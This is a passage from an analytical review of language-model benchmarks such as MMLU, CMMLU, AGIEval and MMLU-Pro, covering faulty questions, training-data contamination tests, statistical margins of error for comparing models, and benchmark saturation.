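Published scores don't show how much the corrections changed the results. With no solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 42.9% on version 1.0 and 46.0% on version 1.1. But its score also rose on the English tasks, whose questions had not changed, so at least part of the increase comes from a different model version or test setup.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

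Later checks suggest that Gema and colleagues missed some faults. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used 79 models' answers on eight MMLU subjects to look for questions that strong models tend to get wrong and weak models tend to get right. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of four sets.

Two licensed medical professionals reviewed Clinical Knowledge and Professional Medicine. Gema and colleagues had found just one faulty question in 100 in each subject. The reviewers found a question whose marked answer is that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, questions about the "second most common" condition with no place or year, and questions about photographs that the benchmark doesn't include. They describe at least six faulty questions in Professional Medicine, where a 1% rate would predict about three.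 The difference could be due to chance, or medical training may help people spot faults that a web search misses.

Relabelling doesn't settle every case either. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked High School Mathematics, but its labels differ slightly from MMLU-Redux's on the 100 questions both cover. Truong and colleagues later found more faulty questions in the same subject.

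Language models cannot yet reliably identify faulty questions. In tests by Gema and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus found more than 80% of the faulty questions when it could consult retrieved passages, but most of the questions it flagged were not faulty. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in the probabilities that models give to each option. Among 373 questions that also appear in MMLU-Redux, its signals detected between two and four of the nine known faults. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) takes the questions that two models both fail and asks a GPT model to answer them again. A mismatch with the key is a reason to check the question, but the GPT model may be wrong instead.

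Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to check questions against 19 rules for writing good exam questions. Ten recent models averaged 77% on MMLU questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the others. When the team removed questions that broke at least two rules from a combined set of 12 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less.

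However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best candidate judge at spotting these writing errors. Balepur and colleagues chose the best judge for each rule, so Gemini probably made many of the decisions. If it tends to flag questions that confuse it, removing them would raise its own score.

The same tool flagged more than one right answer in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which adds options written by a language model that are meant to be wrong. In one MMLU-Pro question, the correct answer is that an element's atomic number changes by "zero", but the added option "does not change" is also correct. Both percentages are probably too high, since the human experts found this fault in only about 1.5% of MMLU.

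## Could a model have seen the questions, or answer them without reading them?

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training (contamination), or it may find the right option through a shortcut, such as a clue in the wording of the options. Either way, its score overstates what it knows. In the best-controlled experiments, recognising MMLU's wording adds only about two points to a model's score, although *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* flags an average of 72.5% of its MMLU questions as memorised.

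### How test questions get into training data

Most contamination is probably accidental. Developers train models on text from the web, where anyone can download MMLU, CMMLU and AGIEval with their answers. Web crawlers collect the benchmark files, as well as blog posts, papers and online quizzes that repeat the questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that a model can get questions indirectly, by training on the output of another model that has seen them. A developer can also add test questions on purpose to raise a model's ranking. Outsiders can rarely tell whether contamination was deliberate, because most companies keep their training data secret.

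Some MMLU questions were circulating before the benchmark existed. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that fewer than 5,000 practice questions were available for the American bar exam. If all 1,534 test questions in Professional Law came from that supply, almost any large collection of bar exam practice questions will include some of them.

Li and colleagues took most CMMLU questions from scanned PDFs to try to keep them out of models' training data. That helped with models trained before 2023, but the questions and answers have been online as plain text since then. The researchers concede that no open benchmark can rule out contamination.

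Zhong and colleagues took AGIEval's 2,000 lawyer-exam questions from JEC-QA's public training set. A developer who uses that set as intended may therefore train on a quarter of AGIEval without knowing it. The LSAT, MATH and AQuA-RAT questions also come from datasets that were public before AGIEval appeared.

### MMLU's early check

Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020 whether GPT-3 had memorised MMLU's questions. A model assigns high probability to text it has memorised, so they measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to the words of each question, without the answer. If memorisation had raised its scores, accuracy should have been higher in subjects with more probable questions. Instead, the correlation across the 57 subjects was negative, at −0.43 without solved examples and −0.56 with them. They concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions, and noted that most questions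 came from PDFs or websites that put the answers on a separate page.

This check is weak evidence about whether today's models have seen the questions. It compares subject averages, so it could easily miss a model that had memorised one question in ten in every subject. GPT-3 also came out before MMLU, so it could only have seen the original sources, whereas later models could have learned from copies of MMLU that have been available for years.

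### Searching for copies

The most direct method is to look for the questions in training text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search tool for 46 terabytes of text, including two collections that developers use for training, the Pile and DCLM. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the collection. The table shows the percentage of dirty questions in samples of 1,000:

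| Text collection | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 13.2 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| DCLM (up to 2022) | 27.7 | 16.2 | 3.1 |
| Web crawl 2025-05 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Web crawl 2025-08 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The Pile's text ends in the year MMLU came out, so most of the 13.2% probably come from source pages rather than copies of the benchmark. Putting answers on separate pages seems to have helped little. Across all 24 benchmarks in the study, 72.5% of the dirty questions in the Pile appeared with the right answer, and more than half of those dirty questions came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

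AGIEval looks much less contaminated, but the search covered the Pile and DCLM, which are mostly English, while 59% of AGIEval's questions are Chinese. Copies of the Chinese questions may therefore exist elsewhere. The search also misses copies with small changes in wording.

These figures give a rough idea of how much exact copies could add to a score. If a model remembers a share c of the questions and has accuracy s on the rest, its measured score is:

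measured score = c + (1 − c) × s

If a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and would otherwise answer a share s of all questions correctly, memory adds c × (1 − s) to its score. Suppose that Hy4 Base, which scored 91.6% on MMLU, remembered the answers to all of the 27.7% of MMLU questions found in DCLM. Its accuracy on the other questions would be 88.4%, so memory would have added 3.2 points. For a model that scored 70%, the same calculation gives 11.5 points.

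Real models retain only some of their training text. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared the scores of more than 20 models on contaminated and clean questions. Most models did better on the contaminated questions in ARC and in HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings, but this did not hold for every benchmark. Larger models seemed to benefit more from contamination.

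Outsiders cannot search the training text of closed models, so for *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, two researchers searched the web instead, using nine questions from each MMLU subject. They flagged a question if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. Of the 513 questions, 13.8% met both conditions. They also estimate that contamination adds 4 points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring it.

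### Asking a model to fill in what is missing

The same researchers removed one wrong option from each question, told the model which option was right and asked it to fill in the missing text. A model that has never seen the question should rarely reproduce a wrong option word for word. The six models did so for 14% of the questions on average.

The paper's headline figure of 72.5% is much higher because it uses looser criteria. A question counted as memorised if the model's guess shared at least half its words with the hidden option, or if the model could restore a word missing from the question. Language models can often restore a missing word in a question they have never seen, because they learn to predict missing words from context. Some hidden options can also be worked out from the visible ones. For example, every question in Moral Scenarios offers the same four combinations of "wrong"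 and "not wrong", so anyone who sees three of them can supply the fourth.

DeepSeek-R1's results are another reason for doubt. It never restored a missing word, while the other five models did so for at least half of the questions. It also answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in the same paper, so the evaluation code probably misread its output.

A better test also includes questions that no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which three models had to guess hidden wrong options in newly generated questions on machine learning and finance. All three guessed correctly much less often than on existing benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro's machine learning questions. This points to contamination in the older tests, unless the wrong options in the new questions are harder to guess.

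Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *MMLU-CF*, giving 40 models questions without the options and checking whether the models reproduced the original options. On MMLU, about four models matched between 1% and 5% of the options, and the others matched less than 1%.

Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model has seen a question. In one example, a model asked to name the disease treated with recombinant alpha-iduronidase also listed MMLU's four options: Fabry disease, Gaucher disease, Hurler syndrome and Pompe disease. All four are inherited enzyme disorders of the same family, in alphabetical order, so a model with medical knowledge could produce the same list without having seen the question.

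### MMLU-CF, a test with hidden questions

Zhao and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built MMLU-CF ("contamination-free") as an alternative to MMLU. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from web pages, cleaned them, and selected 50,000 by difficulty and subject. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then rated the quality of these questions, and the best 20,000 made up the benchmark. To make memorised text less useful, the team applied three rules:

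1. GPT-4o rewords the question.
2. A program shuffles the options.
3. In about half of the questions, "None of the other choices" replaces a random option, which may be the right one.

Half of the questions are public. Microsoft keeps the other 10,000 private as the test set. Developers submit a model and Microsoft's team runs it.

All 50 models that Zhao and colleagues compared scored lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU, by 3 to 19 points. OpenAI's o1 fell from 92.3% to 80.3%, and GPT-4o from 88.0% to 73.4%. The two rankings in the paper's table have a rank correlation of 0.98, and the top five models kept their places, although Zhao and colleagues report that the rankings "changed considerably".

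The changes affected rankings most among models with similar scores. The nine models ranked 6th to 14th on MMLU were within 4.5 points of each other, and 13 of their 36 pairs swapped order on MMLU-CF. For example, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 7th to 11th place, and Qwen2.5-72B rose from 9th to 6th. Some swaps may be unrelated to contamination, because the MMLU scores come from different setups. Several Qwen models' scores are from MMLU-Redux, and one Llama score used a chain-of-thought prompt.

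The lower scores are partly by design, since the team chose harder questions than MMLU's. To separate difficulty from contamination, they applied the three rules to both tests:

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 88.0 | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, after the three rules | 79.8 | 62.1 | 59.1 |
| MMLU-CF, before the three rules | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
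| MMLU-CF, after the three rules | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |
| Extra loss on MMLU | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14.6 points lower on the new benchmark than on MMLU. The new questions were 8.2 points harder for it before any rewriting, and the three rules lowered its score by another 6.4 points, 4.5 of which came from "None of the other choices". The same rules lowered its MMLU score by 8.2 points, so only the 1.8-point difference between the two drops suggests that it had memorised MMLU's wording.

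This method probably underestimates contamination. MMLU-CF's questions also come from public web pages, so models may have seen some of them too. And a model that learned a fact from a leaked question can still answer the reworded version.

### Rewording Chinese and English questions

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, ran similar experiments on M3KE, the Chinese benchmark that shares 158 questions with CMMLU. They had GPT-4 reword its 20,477 questions. They also showed the models the four options with no question at all. The table gives the mean accuracy over M3KE's four subject groups:

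| Model | Original | Reworded question | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 32 | 31 | 27 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 48 | 38 | 28 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 51 | 36 | 27 |
| InternLM-7B | 54 | 41 | 28 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52 | 30 | 26 |
| Qwen-7B | 54 | 39 | 28 |

Rewording lowered the score of every model except the first ChatGLM by 10 to 22 points, far more than it lowered GPT-4o's score on MMLU. Baichuan2 fell from third place to last. Changing the order of the options had a smaller effect.

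Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models memorise more but struggle when the wording changes. Later versions of ChatGLM were also better at reproducing M3KE's questions and options from a partial prompt. However, the paper doesn't describe any check that GPT-4's rewordings kept the original meaning, and a question that has lost a detail is harder for any model. The results also come from small 2023 models on a different benchmark, so they don't show how much contamination there is in 2026 CMMLU scores.

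Liu and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a model by training the first ChatGLM, which came out before M3KE, on 20% to 100% of the benchmark. Its scores generally rose, but even after training on the whole test it mostly scored below ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3. Training on the test therefore doesn't guarantee a top score, at least for a small model with little training on the questions.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* compares models' scores on about 100 MMLU questions before and after GPT-4o paraphrased them. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost about 14 points, while GPT-4o gained 9, though its own wording may have been easier for it to process. The paper also reports two different averages for the same original questions, 61.5% in one table and 66.0% in another, so its figures are only a rough guide.

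### Replacing the right answer with "None of the others"

Sometimes the right answer itself is what a model recognises. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 13,346 MMLU questions. A model then has to reject the three remaining options. They did the same with a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. The table shows accuracy on the English versions of both tests, without solved examples:

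| Model | MMLU | MMLU, "none" | Private exam | Private exam, "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

The models rank very differently on the changed questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 14 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-70B on the original MMLU questions but 20 points behind on the changed ones. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, lost the smallest share of their MMLU scores.

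Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the losses as a sign that models rely on memory, but the experiment also measures reasoning and a habit of avoiding "none" as an answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% that random guessing would give, so it must have avoided that option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that "none" is seldom right.

The private exam allows a fairer estimate of contamination's effect. Across the 16 models in the results table, accuracy fell by an average of 36 points on MMLU and 32 points on the exam. Contamination can't explain the losses on questions that were never public, so it probably accounts for only a few points of the loss on MMLU. In the paper's averages for both tests, the drop was slightly smaller in the original language than in translation, although its abstract reports the opposite as another sign of contamination.

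### Answering from the options alone

Hendrycks and colleagues gave MMLU no large training set, hoping to keep models from learning shortcuts. A model trained on thousands of questions from one source can learn that source's quirks, such as that the right option tends to be longer. But developers now tune models on many multiple-choice questions, so models can learn such shortcuts elsewhere.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. They found no evidence that memorization alone explained this. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options, which takes some knowledge.

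A model that can answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it also sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions selected to expose models that rely on the options alone. With both the question and the options in the prompt, the models showed no such reliance. In M3KE's Chinese exam questions, the options revealed little about the answers, since the six models tested scored only 26% to 28% from the options alone.

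AGIEval also includes a version of its SAT English questions without the reading passages. Without them, GPT-4's score fell from 88.8% to 51.0%, or to 63.6% with solved examples in the prompt. Both lower scores are well above chance. Memory of past papers, general knowledge and clues in the options could each explain part of the remaining score. The experiment can't separate them, but it shows that a high score on a reading test doesn't come entirely from reading the passages.

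The opposite experiment gives the model the question without the options. Comparing AGIEval's multiple-choice and fill-in mathematics tasks, on which GPT-4's scores were far apart, comes close to this, but the two tasks contain different problems. A clean test would use the same questions in both forms. Many MMLU questions can't be tested this way, because a question that begins "Which of the following" has no single answer without its options.

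### Telling a contaminated test from a harder one

A model may score lower on a new or reworded test because it had memorised the old one, or because the new one is harder. A single before-and-after comparison can't show which. Some designs can:

- **Make the same change to unseen questions.** If rewording costs a model 8 points on a public test and 6 on a private one, difficulty explains the 6 and memory may explain the other 2. The experiments on MMLU-CF and the Spanish exam follow this logic. It works best when the two sets are alike in subject and difficulty.
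- **Keep half of the test hidden.** MMLU-CF's public and private halves have similar subjects and difficulty, and models scored about the same on both when it came out. If a later model does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on it.
- **Compare models from before and after publication.** The older model can't have seen the benchmark, so its loss shows how much harder the new version is. The two models need similar ability. Liu and colleagues had an older model in the first ChatGLM, but its 32% was so close to guessing that it had little left to lose.
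- **Test people on both versions.** If people who have seen neither version do equally well on both, the rewording hasn't made the questions harder.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can end up in training data. Anyone who tests a closed model through a company's online service sends that company the questions.

High scores alone don't show that a model has seen the questions, because a model that had learned the material would also score high. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reports that the Chinese benchmark C-Eval is close to saturation and treats this as a sign of significant leakage. But C-Eval keeps its test answers private, so ordinary progress is at least as plausible an explanation.

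## When is the difference between two models large enough to mean something?

In Tencent's 2026 tests, Hy4 Base led DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on MMLU by half a point, or about 70 of 14,042 questions. The DeepSeek model might have scored higher on a different set of similar questions.

### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score on the sample is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool. The standard error gives the typical size of the mistake:

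standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. In about 95% of samples, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score.

| Set of questions | Number | Score | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short subject | 100 | 80% | 4.0 | ±7.8 |
| A subject group | 3,000 | 85% | 0.65 | ±1.3 |
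| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 90% | 0.25 | ±0.5 |

A model that scores 80% on a 100-question subject could have a true score from 72% to 88%. Halving that 8-point margin takes four times as many questions.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions the test contains. It doesn't account for leaked questions, wrong answer keys or changes in the evaluation code, which can move a score by several points. MMLU's questions also aren't a random sample, because its compilers took whatever free questions they could find.

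The formula also assumes that questions are independent, but a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of the questions about it. When Miller allowed for this with Anthropic's models, the standard error became 1.1 times as large on a test with about three questions per passage and 3.05 times as large on one with about sixteen. AGIEval's LSAT reading and SAT English tasks also have several questions per passage, so their real margins of error are wider than the formula gives. AGIEval's 651 LogiQA questions appear in both Chinese and English, so they provide less evidence than 1,302 separate questions would.

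To compare two models that report only their scores, one combines the two standard errors:

standard error of the lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The table applies this to Hy4 Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, assuming that Tencent used every question and weighted them all equally:

| Test | Hy4 Base | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 91.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 | ±0.7 |
| CMMLU | 93.1 | 90.7 | 2.4 | ±0.7 |
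| AGIEval, English | 79.3 | 78.2 | 1.1 | ±2.0 |
| AGIEval, Chinese | 91.2 | 89.8 | 1.4 | ±1.2 |

Only the CMMLU lead is well outside the margin. The lead on AGIEval's Chinese tasks is barely outside it, and would probably fall inside if Tencent gave each task equal weight, because tasks with few questions then add more noise.

### Comparing models question by question

These margins are wider than they need to be, because both models answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, which affects the lead much less. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question and working out the standard error from those differences. Suppose that models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions:

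| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Total** | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A scores 90% and B scores 88%. Using only these totals, the 95% margin on the lead is 2.7 points, so a 2-point lead could be luck. But the models got the same result on 940 questions, which say nothing about which one is better. Only the 60 disagreements matter, and A won 40 of them. For right-or-wrong marking, the paired calculation is:

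standard error of the lead = √(share of disagreements − lead²) / √n

Here the standard error is √(0.06 − 0.0004) / √1,000, or 0.77 points. The margin shrinks to 1.5 points, so A's lead is now larger than chance would usually produce.

The same method could settle the MMLU comparison between Hy4 Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. If they disagreed on fewer than about 1,280 questions (9% of the test), the half-point lead is statistically significant, meaning that luck alone would produce a lead that large less than 5% of the time. The two scores alone aren't enough to work out the number of disagreements. Miller suggests that developers publish the paired standard error or the correlation between the models' answers, either of which allows the same calculation. HELM goes further and publishes every prompt and answer.

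Models that write out their reasoning can answer the same question differently on each run, which adds another source of random variation to their scores. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In his example, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance, since that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance that remains.

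Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. Detecting a true lead of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 970 questions if one model is right and the other wrong on about 11% of them. Under the same assumptions, the smallest lead that can be reliably detected is about 9 points with 100 questions, 1.7 points with 3,000 and 0.8 points with all of MMLU.

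### False alarms across 57 subjects

The 5% risk of a false alarm is for a single comparison. When two equally good models are compared on all 57 MMLU subjects, about three subjects will show a "significant" difference on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or about 95%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 57 subjects, the threshold for each is 0.088%, which is very hard to meet with 100 questions. Suppose two equally good models disagree on 11 of them. Each disagreement is like a coin toss, and one model or the other wins at least 10 of the 11 by chance 1.2% of the time. That would look convincing if this were the only subject. With the correction, even winning all 11 is not quite enough, because that happens by chance 0.098% of the time.

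A lead in one short subject is therefore weak evidence if someone found it by searching through all the subjects. Someone who chose the subject before seeing any scores doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. Comparing only the four subject groups raises the significance threshold to 1.25%, and each group has thousands of questions, so the groups are much better for finding differences between models with similar totals.

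### How solid are the leads at the top of the ranking?

A lead can be too large to be due to chance and still come from a few subjects. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined how often this happens when papers call a model "state of the art". The analysis covers ten public rankings, including HELM's MMLU results as of January 10, 2025. First and second place on MMLU were 0.07 points apart, or about ten of the 14,042 questions.

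Oh compared all 190 pairs of the top 20 models and applied three tests to the model with the higher average in each pair. The example column in the table shows a hypothetical model that beats its rival by 12 points in 10 subjects and trails by 1 point in the other 47, for an average lead of 1.3 points.

| Test | What it measures | Fails at | Example | Winners that fail on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
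| Size of the lead (Cohen's d) | Average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across subjects | 0.2 or less | 0.26 (passes) | 23% |
| Share of subjects won | Subjects in which the winner scores higher, with ties not counted as wins | 60% or less | 18% (fails) | 34% |
| Dependence on a few subjects (breakdown point) | Share of subjects one must remove, starting with the winner's best, before the lead disappears | 20% or less | 12% (fails) | 35% |

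On MMLU, 75 of the 190 winners (39%) failed at least one test. The rate was 53% among the top 10 models and 20% among the top 60, so leads between the very best models, which are the ones developers advertise, are the least reliable.

Even so, MMLU did better than the other nine rankings, where between 42% and 75% of winners failed. It also had the largest share of pairs with a statistically significant difference, at 142 of 190 (75%). The significance test compares the two models' scores subject by subject. Oh doesn't correct for the number of pairs, but if all 20 models were equally good, only about ten pairs would show a significant difference by chance.

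A lead can be real even if it fails one of the tests. A model that is far better at mathematics and slightly worse at everything else can still have a higher average. Chance also affects the test results when subjects are short. If a model is truly 1 point better than another in every subject, and the two disagree on 11% of the questions, it would come out ahead in a 100-question subject only about 56% of the time, which is below the 60% mark.

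Oh attributes the failures to real differences between subjects rather than to a lack of data, because the failure rate varied only moderately, between 30% and 39%, across tests with 7 to 57 subjects. But that experiment varied the number of subjects, not the number of questions in each, so it can't rule out that more questions per subject would make some of the leads look more consistent.

### Saturation

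The HELM results are nearly two years old, and the scores have since moved closer to the top of the scale:

| Test | GPT-4 in 2023 | High scores since |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 91.8 (OpenAI's o1, late 2024); 91.6 (Hy4 Base, 2026) |
| CMMLU | 71.0 | 93.1 (Hy4 Base, 2026) |
| AGIEval | 56.4 | 80.2 (ERNIE 5.0-Base, 2026); 79.3 English and 91.2 Chinese (Hy4 Base, 2026) |

The o1 figure comes from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which also reports that some sites that republish scores now mark MMLU as "saturated" and leave it out of their calculations. MMLU's top score rose by 42.5 points between 2020 and 2023, then by another 5.4 points by late 2024. Faulty questions probably limit the highest achievable score to 95% to 97%, so little room remains for improvement.

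There is no agreed threshold for when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates leading models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a rule of thumb that this happens once many of them score above 90%. By that rule, MMLU is saturated and CMMLU is at least close, since several base models now score above 90% on it. The Chinese part of AGIEval is also close, while the English part still has room for higher scores.

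Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a definition that doesn't depend on a fixed score. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the best score that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but the scores are low, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. They measure how tightly the scores cluster with an index between 0 and 1:

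R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

index = exp(−R²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied reached it. The 60 include AGIEval and MMLU but not CMMLU.

The saturation index labels benchmarks as saturated more readily than it appears to, because Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions when they calculate the standard error. MMLU's 14,042 questions therefore count as about 118. If the top five models score around 90%, the index rates MMLU as highly saturated whenever first and fifth place are within about 2.3 points, although 14,042 questions are usually enough to detect a true lead of 1 point. Using the actual number of questions moved more than 80% of the benchmarks into a different category, though their order changed little. The lenient standard still makes some practical sense,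 because changing the prompt or evaluation code can easily move an MMLU score by 2 points.

Keeping test questions private to limit contamination did not seem to delay saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a firm conclusion. Age and size mattered most, with older and smaller tests more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error.

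Saturation also affects which scores are available. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score, while Indian models get some of their best results on it. A missing score is not evidence that a model would do poorly, nor is it proof that the test is saturated. A developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or because another test makes the model look better.

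### MMLU-Pro and the second Open LLM Leaderboard

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, set out to build a version of MMLU that could separate strong models again. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 until mid-2024, the leading models had all settled at 86% to 87%. The new test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. They made it in four steps:

1. Eight small open models answered the MMLU questions. Wang and colleagues removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models got right.
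2. They added harder questions from a science website and two existing datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench.
3. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring each question from four options to ten.
4. Experts removed bad questions and checked the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro then searched for "wrong" options that were actually right, and the experts reviewed what it found.

The last step removed 1,953 such options from the questions that came from MMLU. As a result, 83% of the questions have ten options and the average is 9.47, so random guessing scores about 11% instead of 25%.

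MMLU-Pro widened the gaps between models. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 1 point on MMLU and by 8.9 points on MMLU-Pro (72.6% against 63.7%). Relative to the standard error, the lead grew about sixfold. Scores also varied less with prompt wording, by about 2 points across 24 prompts compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on MMLU-Pro but tended to lower scores on MMLU. MMLU-Pro therefore measures a different mix of knowledge and reasoning, so a model's rank on it is not simply a more precise version of its MMLU rank.

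The filtering step also puts some models at a disadvantage. The eight small models included versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Yi, and the test keeps only the MMLU questions that were difficult for most of them. Some of their wrong answers came from bad luck rather than lack of knowledge, so these models will score lower on the remaining questions than equally good models not used in the filtering.

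The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard uses MMLU-Pro and five other tests. GPQA has expert-level science questions, and MuSR has long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 reasoning tasks. The leaderboard uses only the hardest problems from the fifth test, MATH.

The leaderboard also applies the correction for guessing before averaging, which can change the order of models. Suppose model A scores 0% on a test with written answers and 52% on a two-option test, while model B scores 10% and 40%. Without the correction, A averages 26% and B averages 25%. If scores below chance count as zero, the correction changes A's 52% to 4% and B's 40% to 0%, so A averages 2% and B averages 5%.

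Similarly, C-Eval's makers stopped maintaining their ranking in July 2025 and made the private test set public, according to the benchmark's *Leaderboard*. Models trained after that date could have seen the test questions and answers.

### Is MMLU-Pro saturated too?

By late 2026, MMLU-Pro could barely distinguish the strongest models. The best score rose from 72.6% when the test came out to 87.1% for GPT-5 in Baidu's tests. GPT-5's 0.2-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about 24 questions, well inside the 95% margin of about 0.9 points. Newer models have probably closed much of the remaining gap to the highest achievable score, which is unknown but likely below 100% because some of the added answer options are also correct.

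Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also no longer includes MMLU-Pro in its index. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of how it tests models, lists MMLU-Pro under "Legacy Evaluations", along with GPQA's hardest set and the original Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU-Pro is still useful for comparing weaker models, whose scores ranged from 16% to 73% when it came out.

Another option is to get more information out of questions that every leading model answers correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the written solutions show which model is stronger. The study used a language model to judge pairs of correct solutions to easy questions, then used these judgements to predict how well each model would do on harder questions that the judge did not see. The predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every model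 the same estimate.

The method was much less reliable for mathematics, where the study used MMLU-Pro questions. It failed to beat the baseline in three of the five half-year periods tested. Judgements calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method can't be applied to most base-model scores on MMLU and CMMLU, because the evaluation code compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, so there is no written solution to judge.
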